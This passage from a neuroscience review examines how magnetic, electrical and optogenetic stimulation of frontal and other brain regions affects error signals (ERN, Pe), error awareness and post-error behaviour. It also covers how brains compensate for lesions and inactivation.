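The effect on the ERN, the study's main prediction, narrowly missed significance. It became significant in an unplanned analysis that adjusted for the P300, a response to the arrows that overlaps with the ERN. The current did not affect patients and healthy people differently.

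All three voltages became more positive by a similar amount. Averaged over the two groups, the gap between errors and correct responses was 8.3 microvolts after sham stimulation and 8.2 after real stimulation. The current therefore barely changed how well this signal separated errors from correct responses. Balzus and colleagues likewise conclude that the current affected the monitoring of responses in general, not of errors in particular.

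A general positive shift could also explain part of the increase in the Pe, which the researchers measured only after errors. They prefer to interpret the increase as extra attentional effort that kept performance stable. The effect remained after they accounted for the P300, but this rules out only one source of overlap.

### Direct current over the forehead

In *The Modulation of Error Processing in the Medial Frontal Cortex*, Bellaïche, Asthana and colleagues (2013) reported the opposite effect on the Pe. They gave three groups of healthy people (48 in total) anodal, cathodal or sham stimulation during a flanker task. One electrode was on the forehead and the other at the back of the head.

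Cathodal current reduced the Pe between 200 and 300 ms after an error but did not significantly change the ERN. After an error, participants slowed by 23 ms in the cathodal and sham groups and by 25 ms in the anodal group. The groups made similar numbers of errors.

The statistical support is weak. The researchers tested the Pe in two time windows, and the result in the later one was just significant (p = 0.049). It would not have been significant after correction for testing both windows.

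If the effect is real, the position of the electrodes may explain why it differs from the one Balzus and colleagues found. The forehead is further from the pre-SMA, and the cathode there may have affected the more frontal regions that contribute to the Pe. The current was also weaker, at about 0.03 milliamps per square centimetre over a larger electrode, half as much as in the experiment by Balzus and colleagues. It also flowed during the task, whereas their participants began the task about 14 minutes after stimulation ended.

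### When signal and behaviour change together

The ERN or Pe changed in all six of the experiments below, but people's handling of errors changed in only two.

| Study | Stimulation | ERN | Pe | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollnik and colleagues | Slow TMS, medial frontal | Smaller | Larger | Slightly fewer errors corrected |
| Reinhart and Woodman | Cathodal current, front midline | Smaller | Larger | More errors, less slowing |
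| Balzus and colleagues | Cathodal current, front midline | Possibly smaller | Larger | No change |
| Huvermann and colleagues | Single pulses, cerebellum | Smaller difference | Larger difference | Same accuracy, fewer switches of choice |
| Masina and colleagues (2019) | Slow TMS, left lateral frontal | No change | Smaller | No change |
| Bellaïche and colleagues | Cathodal current, forehead | No change | Smaller | No change |

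A change in the signal alone shows that stimulation can alter the signal without first altering performance, as Balzus and colleagues point out. It doesn't show that the signal is irrelevant to behaviour, because the change may have been too small to affect performance.

Finding no effect on behaviour is more informative when the measurement is precise. In the experiment by Balzus and colleagues, people slowed by about 36 ms after an error, and the confidence interval for the effect of the current ran from 9 ms less slowing to 11 ms more. The current is therefore unlikely to have removed more than about a quarter of the normal slowing. The experiment by Masina and colleagues is much less informative about slowing, because participants did not slow after errors in any session. Pressing the space bar to report the error probably interfered with the slowing.

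Another problem is that improvements after errors may only reflect better performance on the task as a whole. In *Stimulating the Performance Monitoring Network*, a thesis on a difficult visual task, anodal current over the medial frontal cortex made people slow down more and respond more accurately after errors, but it also improved their overall accuracy.

### Do people notice fewer errors?

Few of these studies measured awareness directly. *Possible Role of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex in Error Awareness* (Masina, Vallesi and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments that did. Participants did a similar colour-word task and received the pulses just after an error, while they were presumably still realising they had made one.

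In the first experiment, 20 people received pairs of pulses over the left or right lateral frontal cortex or the vertex. The pulses did not affect how many errors they reported. The researchers suspected that the pulses had made everyone more alert and so hidden any specific effect. They tested 19 other people without TMS, who took 503 ms to report an error, compared with 445 ms for the TMS group in its first session, when the site of stimulation varied from person to person.

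In the third experiment, another 20 people received single pulses, half as many in total. They reported 98% of their errors on mismatched colours when no pulse followed the error and 95% when a pulse came 200 ms after it. Stimulating either lateral site lowered the rate compared with stimulating the vertex, but the difference was significant only when the researchers combined the two pulse times. They found no effect for errors on repeated words, which people noticed only about 80% of the time.

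A loss of three percentage points is hard to interpret. Each person made only about five colour errors per session without a pulse, so one unreported error would lower that person's score by 20 points. The score also doesn't count false alarms, so the pulses may only have made people more reluctant to press the space bar.

The earlier experiment that Masina and colleagues set out to follow up provides better evidence for an improvement. Its participants were aged 65 to 86 and noticed only about half of their errors. Anodal current over the right lateral frontal cortex raised that share, and the same team replicated the result in a separate experiment. The results may differ partly because the older people had much more room to improve than young adults who already report almost every error.

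### Alternating current at the theta rhythm

Slow brain waves of about four to seven cycles per second, called theta, grow stronger over the medial frontal cortex after errors and during conflict. If theta carries a signal to be more careful, applying a current at the same frequency might change how people respond after a mistake.

Fusco, Scandola and colleagues (2018), in *Midfrontal Theta transcranial Alternating Current Stimulation modulates behavioural adjustment after error execution*, tested this on 36 people. Participants did a letter flanker task in six blocks while counting letters of a particular colour. They received current at 2, 6, 11, 21 or 60 cycles per second in five blocks and sham stimulation in the other.

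On trials without conflict, people slowed down by 22 ms after an error with sham stimulation but by only 3 ms with the theta current (6 cycles per second). Their accuracy after errors did not fall. The theta current had no such effect on conflict trials, and no other frequency differed significantly from sham.

Fusco and colleagues reported no significant difference between theta and the other frequencies, so the result doesn't establish that theta is special. The comparison with sham was only just significant (p = 0.042).

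The direction of the effect is also puzzling. Fusco and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which stronger theta after errors was associated with more slowing, so a current that strengthened theta should have made people slower. In an earlier experiment by van Driel and colleagues, theta current did slow people down, though on trials with little conflict rather than after errors. Fusco and colleagues suggest that their current made communication between brain regions more efficient, but it could equally have disrupted the natural rhythm. They did not record brain activity, so they can't tell whether theta became stronger or weaker. The location is also uncertain, because the second electrode was over the parietal cortex, close to where the Pe is largest.

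### Sham stimulation and control sites

TMS clicks, taps the scalp and can make muscles twitch, and weak electrical currents make the skin tingle or itch. These sensations can distract people, make them more alert or lead them to expect a change in their performance. A good control condition should therefore feel the same as real stimulation and differ only in its effect on the target region.

Sham stimulation is fairly easy to disguise with direct current because the tingling fades after the first minute or so. In the sham sessions run by Balzus and colleagues, the current rose as usual but stopped after 40 seconds. Participants could not tell the real session from the sham one when asked afterwards.

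Hoogeveen, Schjoedt and van Elk (2018), in *Did I Do That?*, gave people only placebo stimulation but led them to expect that it would improve or impair their performance. Those who expected an improvement had a larger ERN. An unblinded study could therefore find a change in the ERN that the current did not cause.

Sham TMS is less convincing because a coil that delivers no effective pulse feels different from an active one. Many researchers instead stimulate another part of the head, usually the vertex. This controls for the clicks and much of the sensation, and tests whether the location matters. If Masina and colleagues had compared lateral frontal stimulation only with no stimulation, they might have concluded from the 58 ms difference in reporting speed between people with and without TMS that lateral frontal stimulation speeds up error detection.

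Rollnik and colleagues compared stimulation with no stimulation, but two features of their design partly make up for this weakness. They delivered the pulses before the task rather than during it, and stimulating the lateral site, which should have been about as distracting, left the ERN and Pe unchanged.

An active control site may not be neutral. In the imaging experiment cited by Huvermann and colleagues, vertex stimulation reduced activity in the region that may produce the ERN. If this happened in their own study, it would have weakened the ERN in the control session, and the comparison would understate the effect of cerebellar stimulation. They also note that cerebellar stimulation may have activated the neck muscles more than vertex stimulation did, although participants' ratings of discomfort and neck pain did not differ significantly.

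### Small samples and the dispute over visual confidence

Small studies tend to overestimate the effects they find, since only a large difference reaches significance in a small sample. This probably happened with direct current over the front midline. Reinhart and Woodman found an effect on the ERN of 0.91 standard deviations of the difference between sessions. The figures that Balzus and colleagues published imply an effect of about 0.24, and the upper end of their confidence interval is about half the original effect.

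An 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 would require more than 130 people, each tested twice, and all the experiments described here had far fewer. The smaller effect may also have other causes, such as the different task or the timing. Balzus and colleagues cite an experiment with a more focused form of current in which the ERN did not change until 30 minutes after stimulation. By that point, their own participants had finished the task or were about to. Balzus and colleagues also couldn't rule out a meaningful effect, because their test did not exclude a reduction of 1.34 microvolts or more.

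Results can also depend on which participants the researchers exclude, as a dispute about confidence in visual judgements shows. In *Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal cortex impairs metacognitive visual awareness* (2010), Rounis and colleagues applied theta-burst TMS, which delivers rapid groups of three pulses five times a second, to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex on both sides. Afterwards, people's ratings of how clearly they had seen a stimulus were less accurate predictors of whether their answers were right. The researchers had kept performance on the visual task constant, so the stimulation seemed to impair self-judgement selectively.

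Bor and colleagues tried to repeat the result in 2017 and added an active control site. They found no loss of self-judgement, either when they compared separate groups or when, in a second experiment, they tested the same people with and without prefrontal stimulation. They had excluded participants whose data were unsuitable for the analysis. When they put those participants back in, the impairment appeared, but they considered that result invalid.

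The disagreement comes partly from the mathematics of d′ and related measures, including the meta-d′ that Fleming and Lau recommend. These measures use the function z, which is very steep near 0 and 1. If someone's false alarms rise from 50 to 51 in 100 trials, z changes by only 0.03, but if they rise from one to two, it changes by 0.27. One accidental key press can therefore look like a substantial change in self-judgement. Removing people with extreme rates avoids this problem but shrinks the sample. Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters objected in 2018 that the exclusions had made a real effect harder to detect.

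This problem is even more likely in studies of error awareness because many people, including most of the healthy participants Modirrousta and Fellows tested, never flag a correct response as an error. Their false-alarm rate is zero, which has no finite z-score. Researchers then have to adjust the rate, exclude most of their participants or use a measure such as AUROC, which requires graded ratings instead of a single error key.

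## Electrodes in the frontal cortex: microstimulation

In microstimulation, a researcher passes a weak current through the tip of a fine electrode inside the brain. The current adds activity to a region to test whether that region can drive behaviour, whereas lesions and muscimol remove activity to test whether behaviour depends on the region. As with magnetic stimulation, the effects can spread along nerve fibres to connected regions.

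### Better stopping with a weak current

Besides its error neurons, the supplementary eye field has neurons that respond to conflict and rewards. In 2006, Veit Stuphorn and Jeffrey Schall tested whether the area also influences a monkey's behavior. Vanderbilt University's *How does the brain control impulsive behavior?* describes the experiment, in which macaques did an eye-movement version of the stop-signal task. They earned juice for looking at a target, or for keeping their gaze still if a stop sign followed. With a weak current in the supplementary eye field, the monkeys obeyed the stop sign more often and took longer to start their eye movements.

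The delay may explain the better stopping. *Cognitive Control and Automatic Interference in Mind and Brain* sets out the standard account, in which a "go" process and a "stop" process race each other and the eyes move if "go" finishes first. If the stop sign comes 120 ms after the target and the stop process needs another 100 ms, any movement that would start within 220 ms of the target still happens. If starting times follow a normal curve with a mean of 230 ms and a standard deviation of 30 ms, 37% of movements start too early to be stopped. A current that delays every movement by 15 ms cuts this to 20%, although the stop process is no faster.

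Anything that delays eye movements should therefore improve stopping, even a crude disturbance of the system that produces them. Stimulation outside the supplementary eye field can also cause such delays. In *Electrical stimulation of macaque lateral prefrontal cortex modulates oculomotor behavior*, a fairly strong current applied to the outer side of the frontal lobe delayed simple eye movements towards the opposite side by about 25 ms.

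Stuphorn and Schall therefore needed a second task, with the same eye movements but no stop signs. Schall reported that the monkeys did this task much faster with the current on, so the current was not simply slowing their eyes. Because the tasks differed only in whether the monkeys might have to stop, the current must have affected something that depends on the situation, such as how cautiously the monkeys respond.

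This is good evidence that the supplementary eye field can influence control, but it does not show that the area detects errors. The stimulation altered the timing of the movement, so it took effect before there was a response to evaluate. It also presumably excited error, conflict and reward neurons together, so the effect can't be attributed to any one type. A monkey that waits longer on the current trial has not necessarily learned anything from an earlier one, although Vanderbilt University presents the result as evidence about learning from mistakes.

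### Replacing an automatic response with a correct one

In *Switching from automatic to controlled action by monkey medial frontal cortex*, Isoda and Hikosaka (2007) stimulated the pre-SMA of monkeys that had to break a habit. A pink target and a yellow target appeared on opposite sides of a white spot. The spot then turned pink or yellow, and the monkey had to look at the target of that colour. The colour stayed the same for one to ten trials and then switched.

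After a run of pink trials, looking at the pink target became automatic. When the spot turned yellow, the monkeys' fastest eye movements still tended to go to pink, while later ones were more often correct. Many pre-SMA neurons fired on these switch trials but not on the others. Hikosaka and Isoda explain in *Switching from automatic to controlled behavior* that the neurons fired early enough to affect the choice when the monkey switched correctly, but only after the eyes had gone to the wrong target when it failed.

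If we looked only at failed trials, these cells would look like error neurons. The successful trials suggest that they help the animal switch, and that their signal comes too late on failed trials. Some activity that follows mistakes in other tasks could have the same explanation.

Stimulating the pre-SMA early in a switch trial replaced automatic wrong responses with slower correct ones. The fastest movements were the most likely to be wrong, so a simple delay could have helped here too. But the pre-SMA seemed to do more than delay movements in a further test, where the monkeys sometimes had to withhold the movement. Some of its neurons suppressed the automatic movement, others promoted the alternative, and the suppressing neurons tended to fire first.

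According to Hikosaka and Isoda, repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation over the human pre-SMA makes people worse on switch trials but not on other trials. If humans and monkeys are alike in this respect, the pre-SMA can drive a switch and is also needed for one. But the monkeys switched because the spot changed colour, not because they had noticed a mistake. Hikosaka and Isoda think that switching after a failure depends on the anterior cingulate instead.

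### Why the effect depends on the task

Stimulating the same area can also make control worse. In *Short-duration stimulation of the supplementary eye fields perturbs anti-saccade performance*, Chapman and Corneil (2014) trained two monkeys to look either towards a light that appeared to one side (a pro-saccade) or away from it (an anti-saccade), depending on the colour of a central spot. Anti-saccades are harder because the animal has to suppress the urge to look at the light and work out the opposite position.

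The researchers stimulated 52 sites in the supplementary eye field with ten-pulse bursts that lasted 30 ms, too short to move the eyes directly. Each burst came at one of eight moments, from 1,150 ms before the light to 110 ms after it. Bursts before the light had almost no effect on errors. Bursts after it made anti-saccades slower and less accurate, and the later they came, the more errors the monkeys made. On pro-saccade trials, the monkeys made fewer errors than usual.

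Chapman and Corneil argue that stimulation disturbs an area most when the task is using it, and the supplementary eye field is more active on anti-saccade trials. They explain the delays in the stop-signal task in the same way. If they are right, Stuphorn and Schall's monkeys may have stopped better because the current disrupted and slowed a busy network, not because it strengthened control. This does not easily explain why responses were faster when there were no stop signals, since disturbing an area that the task hardly uses should have little effect.

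In *Electrical microstimulation in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex*, Kunimatsu and Tanaka used stimulation to alter the timing of eye movements that monkeys started without a prompt. Chapman and Corneil report that weak current in the supplementary eye field delays such self-timed movements but not movements to a remembered place.

| Task during stimulation of the supplementary eye field | Effect |
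|---|---|
| Look at the target, but stop if told to | Slower, better stopping |
| Look at the target, no stop signs | Faster |
| Look away from the light | Slower, more errors |
| Look towards the light | Fewer errors |
| Look at a time of the monkey's choosing | Slower |
| Look at a remembered place | No delay |

The comparison is imperfect because both the currents and the tasks differed. Chapman and Corneil used a considerably stronger current than Stuphorn and Schall, in much shorter bursts. A monkey that waits will stop more often, but on an anti-saccade trial it still has to work out where to look.

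The effect even depends on which muscles the researcher measures. The bursts that disrupted anti-saccades also activated neck muscles that turn the head away from the stimulated side, and did so more strongly on anti-saccade trials. Stimulation would have seemed to boost the area's output if only the neck had been recorded, but to impair the area if only eye movements had.

### Slower responses in surgical patients

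Before epilepsy surgery, doctors often stimulate the brain through implanted electrodes to find tissue they should not remove. They use several milliamps, far more than researchers use in monkeys, and look for abilities that fail while the current is on. Here the stimulation acts like a temporary lesion, although it is unclear whether the current mainly excites or inhibits the tissue.

Usami, Matsumoto and colleagues (2013), in *Pre-SMA actively engages in conflict processing in human*, gave one such patient a flanker task. They stimulated the deeper part of the pre-SMA, a site about a centimetre above it and a site on the outer side of the frontal lobe. Only stimulating the deeper site had a significant effect. When the flankers conflicted with the middle arrow, the patient took 797 ms to respond with the current on and 711 ms in a sham session. Without conflict he took 658 ms and 600 ms,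 a difference that was not significant. The two delays are similar enough that the current may have slowed all his responses, not just those involving conflict.

Another weakness is that the sham session always came first at each site. The patient also had a tumour in the neighbouring SMA. He made only one error in 288 trials, so the experiment provides no information about how he monitored his mistakes.

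In a larger study, *Secondary motor areas for response inhibition* (Takeyama, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2022), the same group stimulated 12 sites in seven patients. Eleven of the sites were in the pre-SMA and the premotor areas on the outer side of the frontal lobe. The patients pressed a button when green arrowheads appeared and held back when the arrowheads were red. On a third of the trials, half a second of current began as the arrowheads appeared. The rest were sham trials, in which the equipment made the same clicking sound without delivering current.

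The current slowed responses at eight of the 12 sites. At three sites, all in the left hemisphere, it made patients press more often when they should have held back, and at one site in the pre-SMA it reduced these errors. Slowing alone can't explain the extra errors, because waiting longer should make it easier to hold back.

The evidence for these failures is thin. Each site had only 24 stimulated trials on which the patient had to hold back, so a single extra press raises the error rate by about four percentage points. With 12 sites and a threshold of 0.05, chance would produce a significant result at about 0.6 sites on average. Three sites is more than chance predicts, but the opposite result at a fourth makes it harder to say what effect the current had.

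Language may also have played a part. Patients failed to hold back more often during stimulation at both sites where stronger current had interrupted speech and reading, but at only one of seven sites where it had interrupted movement. Takeyama and colleagues suggest that the language sites, which lie further forward, help to plan an action according to the current rule. A patient who briefly forgot the rule "red means wait" would press the button even if stopping and error monitoring both worked normally. The researchers did not ask the patients whether they had noticed their wrong presses.

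### What patients feel when the cingulate is stimulated

Patients can also describe what stimulation feels like. In *The will to persevere induced by electrical stimulation*, Parvizi, Rangarajan and colleagues (2013) stimulated the anterior midcingulate cortex, part of the dACC region, in two people with epilepsy. Both expected an imminent challenge and felt determined to overcome it. According to Scientific American's *Will to Persevere Can Be Triggered by Electric Stimulation*, one of them felt shaky in the chest and had a sense of foreboding, but was positive about the challenge. His heart also beat faster.

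The controls were good for a study of two people. HealthDay's *Could Electrical Brain Stimulation Boost Perseverance?* reports that the patients felt none of this when the current was delivered only 5 mm away, or when doctors said they were stimulating but delivered no current. So suggestion alone probably didn't produce the feelings. The bodily changes might have, because someone whose heart suddenly races may conclude that something difficult is coming.

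William Seeley, a neurologist who was not involved in the study, told Quanta Magazine that the patients seemed to feel a need to act and endure (*Inside the Brain's Salience Network, the Will to Press On*, 2013). A researcher quoted by National Geographic connected the reports to a theory that the region determines how much effort an action deserves. He suggested that the foreboding would correspond to the burden of the effort and the determination would correspond to the commitment to make it, but he advised caution about both the findings and their resemblance to the theory.

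These accounts fit a role in control better than one in detecting errors, because the patients described a difficulty ahead of them rather than a mistake they had just made. But they were not judging their own answers in a task, so even if stimulation produced an error signal, there might have been no answer for it to apply to.

### Making a correct response seem wrong

A more direct test would be to create an error signal after a correct response, separating the signal from the surprise and competing responses that usually accompany a real mistake. If current in the pre-SMA made people believe that a correct response was wrong, the activity it produced would be enough to cause that belief.

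One web search and one search of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, found no study in which frontal stimulation made a person or an animal treat a correct response as an error. These two searches could easily have missed one.

The experiment could use the flanker task. On randomly chosen correct trials, the current would start within about 100 ms of the key press, when error neurons normally respond. If the brain uses these neurons' signal to detect errors, people should report mistakes they did not make, sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, and perhaps slow down on the next trial. If the current only makes the hand more likely to press a key, the false reports should disappear when people answer aloud, and extra presses should also occur when the current comes before the arrows appear.

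*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning is causally supported by Anterior Cingulate Cortex and Striatum* (Treuting, Banaie Boroujeni and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest result in the frontal cortex. Two monkeys learned by trial and error which feature of an object, such as its colour, earned tokens, which they collected to get a drink. A monkey chose an object by looking at it for 0.7 seconds. The researchers stimulated the anterior cingulate for 0.3 seconds when the monkey chose the rewarded object in some blocks of trials, and when it chose an unrewarded one in others. The table gives the average number of trials the monkeys needed to learn the hardest version of the task.

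| Stimulation of the cingulate | Monkey F | Monkey I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 15.0 |
| During rewarded choices | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| During unrewarded choices | 19.3 | 17.3 |

Only stimulation during rewarded choices slowed learning significantly. A false error signal would have roughly this effect, because an animal that mistook a good choice for an error would learn less from its reward. But the current ended before the monkey had finished choosing, and the tokens then showed that the choice was right. Treuting and colleagues think the current made it harder for the monkeys to link the reward to the right feature and led them to explore more. The study did not measure whether the monkeys believed they had made a mistake.

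Researchers have come closer to inducing a false error in a simpler kind of learning. If an experimenter secretly moves a target while the eyes are moving toward it, the eyes land in the wrong place. Over many such trials, the movement changes until the eyes land near the target's new position. Kojima and Soetedjo (2017), in *Change in sensitivity to visual error in superior colliculus during saccade adaptation*, describe evidence that the error signal for this learning comes from the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes. *Salient Distractors Can Induce Saccade Adaptation* notes that weak stimulation of the superior colliculus immediately after an eye movement produced very similar learning.

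The current arrives just after the response, as in the proposed flanker experiment. But this kind of learning gradually recalibrates a movement and does not require the animal to judge that it was wrong. The stimulation may also have worked by drawing attention to another place, as weak current in the superior colliculus can.

A false error signal may be harder to produce in the frontal cortex, where some error neurons fire less after a mistake. A current that excites most cells near the electrode would not reproduce this pattern, whereas activation steering in a network can increase the activity of some components and decrease that of others at the same time. If people still judged their correct responses accurately during stimulation, the brain might not use the pre-SMA signal to detect errors, or the current might have failed to imitate it.

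## How brains compensate for damage and stimulation

After an injury, other tissue or a different strategy can restore behaviour that the damage initially impaired. This can make an important region look unnecessary, and it may be why patients with dACC damage still corrected most of their errors, though slowly. Compensation can take less than a second, a few hundred trials or several days, so the results depend on when researchers run the test.

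Most of the evidence comes from studies of functions other than error monitoring, such as short-term memory, choosing movements and birdsong. Two of the studies measured confidence, but none tested whether people or animals noticed their own errors, so the idea that error monitoring recovers in similar ways is an assumption.

### Within a single trial

The fastest recovery occurred in an experiment on short-term memory. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) trained mice to feel the position of a pole with their whiskers, wait 1.7 seconds, and then lick left or right for water. During the wait, premotor neurons in both hemispheres fire differently depending on which way the mouse will lick.

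The researchers used light to silence one side early in the wait. By the end of the wait, the difference in firing between left and right trials had largely returned, to 2.24 spikes per second compared with 2.87 on undisturbed trials. The mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials, down from 83.9%. When they silenced both sides, the neurons lost the information about the coming choice. Earlier experiments in mice had found the same contrast and shown that input from the other side helps the silenced side recover.

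Carrying the same information in both hemispheres did not guarantee good recovery. In some mice, each side kept its information while the other was silent, and these mice recovered well. In others, silencing the left side also wiped out the information on the right, and recovery was poor. The leading side depended on the task, with the right hemisphere leading when the pole stood on the mouse's left instead of its right. Finding the same signal in two places therefore doesn't establish that either could replace the other. A researcher who silenced only the left side could also reach opposite conclusions from two healthy mice.

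Fast compensation can also affect confidence. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) had two monkeys judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. On half of the trials, the monkey could decline to answer and take a small, certain reward, a sign of low confidence. On a random half of the trials, light suppressed a small cluster of neurons in area MT, a visual region where each neuron responds best to one direction of motion.

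With the light on, the monkeys chose the cluster's preferred direction less often, and their confidence changed as if the motion in that direction had weakened. The table gives the equivalent change in the share of dots moving together, in percentage points.

| Trials | Shift in choice | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Short displays, early in the session | −4.7 | −5.7 |
| Long displays, early in the session | −0.6 | +0.4 |
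| All displays, first 500 trials | −3.5 | −3.8 |
| All displays, later trials | −0.7 | +0.1 |

The effect was largely limited to displays shorter than about 350 ms. This is odd because the light suppressed the neurons equally at the start of short and long displays, and the monkeys couldn't know in advance how long a display would last. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that areas that use MT's output give it less weight once it looks abnormal and rely on other neurons instead, but they call this speculative.

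The figures come only from trials where firing fell by more than 25%, a cutoff the researchers describe as arbitrary, and most single sessions showed no reliable effect. Choice and confidence shifted together, so the experiment fits a first-order account, where both are based on the same evidence. It doesn't suggest that MT has a separate role in self-judgement.

### Within a session

The same monkeys also adapted over a longer period. After 500 trials, or about 40 minutes, the light had almost no effect on choice or confidence, although it now suppressed the neurons by 40%, up from 28%. The monkeys probably did not learn this from losing rewards, because they earned about 4% more on trials with the light on. In an earlier experiment on one of these monkeys, the effects of electrical stimulation did not fade. Brains may therefore compensate more easily for silenced neurons than for added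 activity, though an older study found that the effects of stimulation also wear off.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found that the effects of a much larger inactivation faded in a similar way. They silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which helps to plan eye movements, in one hemisphere in each of four monkeys, using muscimol in three and a chemogenetic treatment in the fourth. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, two judged which of two flashes had come first, and all four answered by looking left or right. The study measured their choices but not their confidence.

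At first, the monkeys avoided looking towards the side opposite the silenced area, even when the correct answer was there. In sessions with a clear initial bias, they got about 60% of those trials right, compared with 80–100% when the correct answer was on the same side as the silenced area. The bias shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly gone by trial 500, even though the neurons stayed silent. It also weakened from session to session in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

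The recovery was specific to the task. At the end of a session, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. Silencing LIP was therefore still affecting their behaviour, but a researcher who tested only the practised task late in the session would have missed the effect.

Two earlier studies had injected muscimol into LIP and found little or no effect on similar decisions. Jeurissen and colleagues silenced about 1.5 times as much tissue, and they suspect that the neurons spared in the earlier studies had compensated quickly. But larger injections can also silence tissue outside the target region. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* explains that this can exaggerate the region's role, just as silencing too little of the region can hide it.

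Brain scans suggest where the compensation might come from. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes an experiment in which monkeys with LIP silenced in one hemisphere sometimes still chose the target on the affected side. On those trials, several frontal, parietal and temporal areas in both hemispheres were more active. The extra activity may have made these choices possible or accompanied the greater effort they required.

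These results make the length of a test important. In their study of monkeys' memory judgements, Miyamoto and colleagues recorded only about 60 bets after each injection, so slow compensation was unlikely to hide an effect. Averaging over a session of 1,000 trials could hide the effect completely.

### Over several days

Permanent damage gives an animal more time to adapt than brief silencing does, which can hide the lost region's role. *Cortex commands the performance of skilled movement* therefore used light to silence the cortex of mice within a trial, before they could learn a way around the loss. But sudden silencing can also make a region seem necessary when it isn't, by disrupting behaviour that doesn't need it.

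In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 ms apart. Muscimol in the motor cortex severely disrupted this skill in five rats, and activating the region with light did the same in five others. But rats whose motor cortex the team had permanently destroyed performed normally when tested 5 to 10 days later, with no practice in between. Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (2015) reports that the team discovered this contrast by chance, after an injection damaged one rat's motor cortex. They destroyed the rest of the region, and ten days later the rat could still do the task.

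The lack of practice matters because learning a new strategy, or training other tissue to do the job, should require experience with the task. The rats also made the same individual paw movements as before the lesion. The motor cortex was therefore probably not storing or producing the skill, though rats do need it to learn the skill.

The researchers studied zebra finches to work out what might have gone wrong. A region called Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the bird's song. Muscimol in Nif made the songs of five adult birds resemble the babbling of a young bird. Five birds with permanent damage to Nif sang almost normally when they started singing again two days after surgery.

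The team then damaged Nif on one side while recording from HVC, and analysed the four birds that had lost more than 80% of it. HVC's activity immediately fell sharply, and its pattern during song changed. Both recovered over the next few days, and the song was back to normal by the second day. In a simulation, HVC recovered in a similar way if its neurons became easier to excite after losing their usual input. The sudden loss of Nif had evidently disturbed HVC, even though HVC could produce the song without Nif.

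Otchy and colleagues call a region "permissive" if its activity allows another circuit to work but provides no information essential to the behaviour, and "instructive" if it contributes information or computation that the behaviour needs and can't get elsewhere. Suddenly silencing either kind of region can impair behaviour. Recovery doesn't fully settle which kind a region is. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that the damaged area may never have been directly involved, or that another area may have compensated for its loss.

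In Narayanan's rats, silencing the medial frontal cortex with muscimol abolished the slowing after errors, but it also changed slow oscillations in the motor cortex. The medial frontal cortex may normally send a signal to slow down, or silencing it suddenly may have disturbed motor circuits that produce the slowing themselves. Testing the rats again some days after a permanent lesion, with no practice in between, would help separate these explanations.

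### Exposing a takeover with a second disturbance

If another region has taken over, disturbing that region should bring the impairment back. O'Shea, Johansen-Berg and colleagues studied such a takeover in healthy people in *Functionally-specific reorganisation in human dorsal premotor cortex* (2007). The left dorsal premotor cortex specialises in choosing between actions. Eleven people received slow TMS over it for 15 minutes and then did two tasks in a brain scanner, one requiring a choice between responses and the other only a simple response.

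The TMS made the motor system less excitable but did not affect performance in the scanner. During the choice task, however, the right premotor cortex and connected areas of the medial frontal cortex were more active than in a session without TMS. This increase was specific to the task and the stimulated region, since it did not occur during the simple task and TMS over the left sensorimotor cortex did not produce the same pattern.

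Increased activity in a region doesn't by itself prove that the region is compensating. According to Medical Xpress' *The brain can rapidly reorganise to recover from damage* (2007), people were slower to choose immediately after transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) but performed normally again within four minutes. When the researchers then disrupted the right premotor cortex, performance worsened again, so that region was evidently supporting the recovered behaviour.

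This two-step test needs a control in which researchers disturb only the second region. If that alone impairs performance just as much, people may always have depended on the region. Research on stroke patients provides such a comparison. TMS over the premotor cortex on the undamaged side can impair movements of a recovered hand in a way it doesn't in healthy people.

None of the stimulation studies of error monitoring described earlier included a second disturbance, but adding one could help test whether a later process compensates for an earlier one. The Pe was larger after slow TMS over the medial frontal cortex, which may reflect such compensation, and TMS over the left lateral frontal cortex can reduce the Pe. Researchers could apply both and ask people to report their errors. If people missed many more errors than the two separate effects would predict, the later process was probably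 compensating.

### Takeover, strategy or a change in caution

People can also recover by doing the task differently. Someone who has lost a fast internal error signal might respond more slowly and so make fewer mistakes. They might also learn to check the visible result of each key press against the arrow on the screen. Their score could then return to normal even though no other brain region had taken over the lost function.

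| Possible reason for recovery | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Another region has taken over | Disturbing that region brings the impairment back |
| The person responds more slowly | The impairment returns under a strict time limit |
| The person watches for visible results | The impairment returns when the results are hidden |
| Connected circuits have settled down | Behaviour recovers without practice, along with activity in those circuits |
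| The person says "error" more readily | False alarms rise and d′ stays low |

A single test may not distinguish a replacement circuit from a change in strategy. Disturbing the visual cortex would impair a person's ability to check the screen, which could be mistaken for evidence of a takeover. A time limit might disrupt a slow replacement circuit as well as a cautious strategy. Researchers would therefore need to use several of these tests and record response times and false alarms throughout.

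### Why single lesions understate a pair

Suppose a brain has two independent ways of detecting its errors, and each catches 60% of them. Both miss an error 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so together they catch 84%. If the brain loses one of them, it still catches 60% of its errors, a drop of 24 percentage points, but if it loses both, it catches none.

Losing each route separately lowers detection by a combined 48 points, but losing both at once lowers it by 84. The difference comes from the 36% of errors that both routes catch, because when only one route is lost, the other still catches them. If the routes caught the same errors, together they would catch only 60%, and losing one would make no difference.

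Now suppose that the surviving route improves after the lesion and catches 80% of errors.

| Routes still working | Errors caught at first | Errors caught after compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 84% | 84% |
| One | 60% | 80% |
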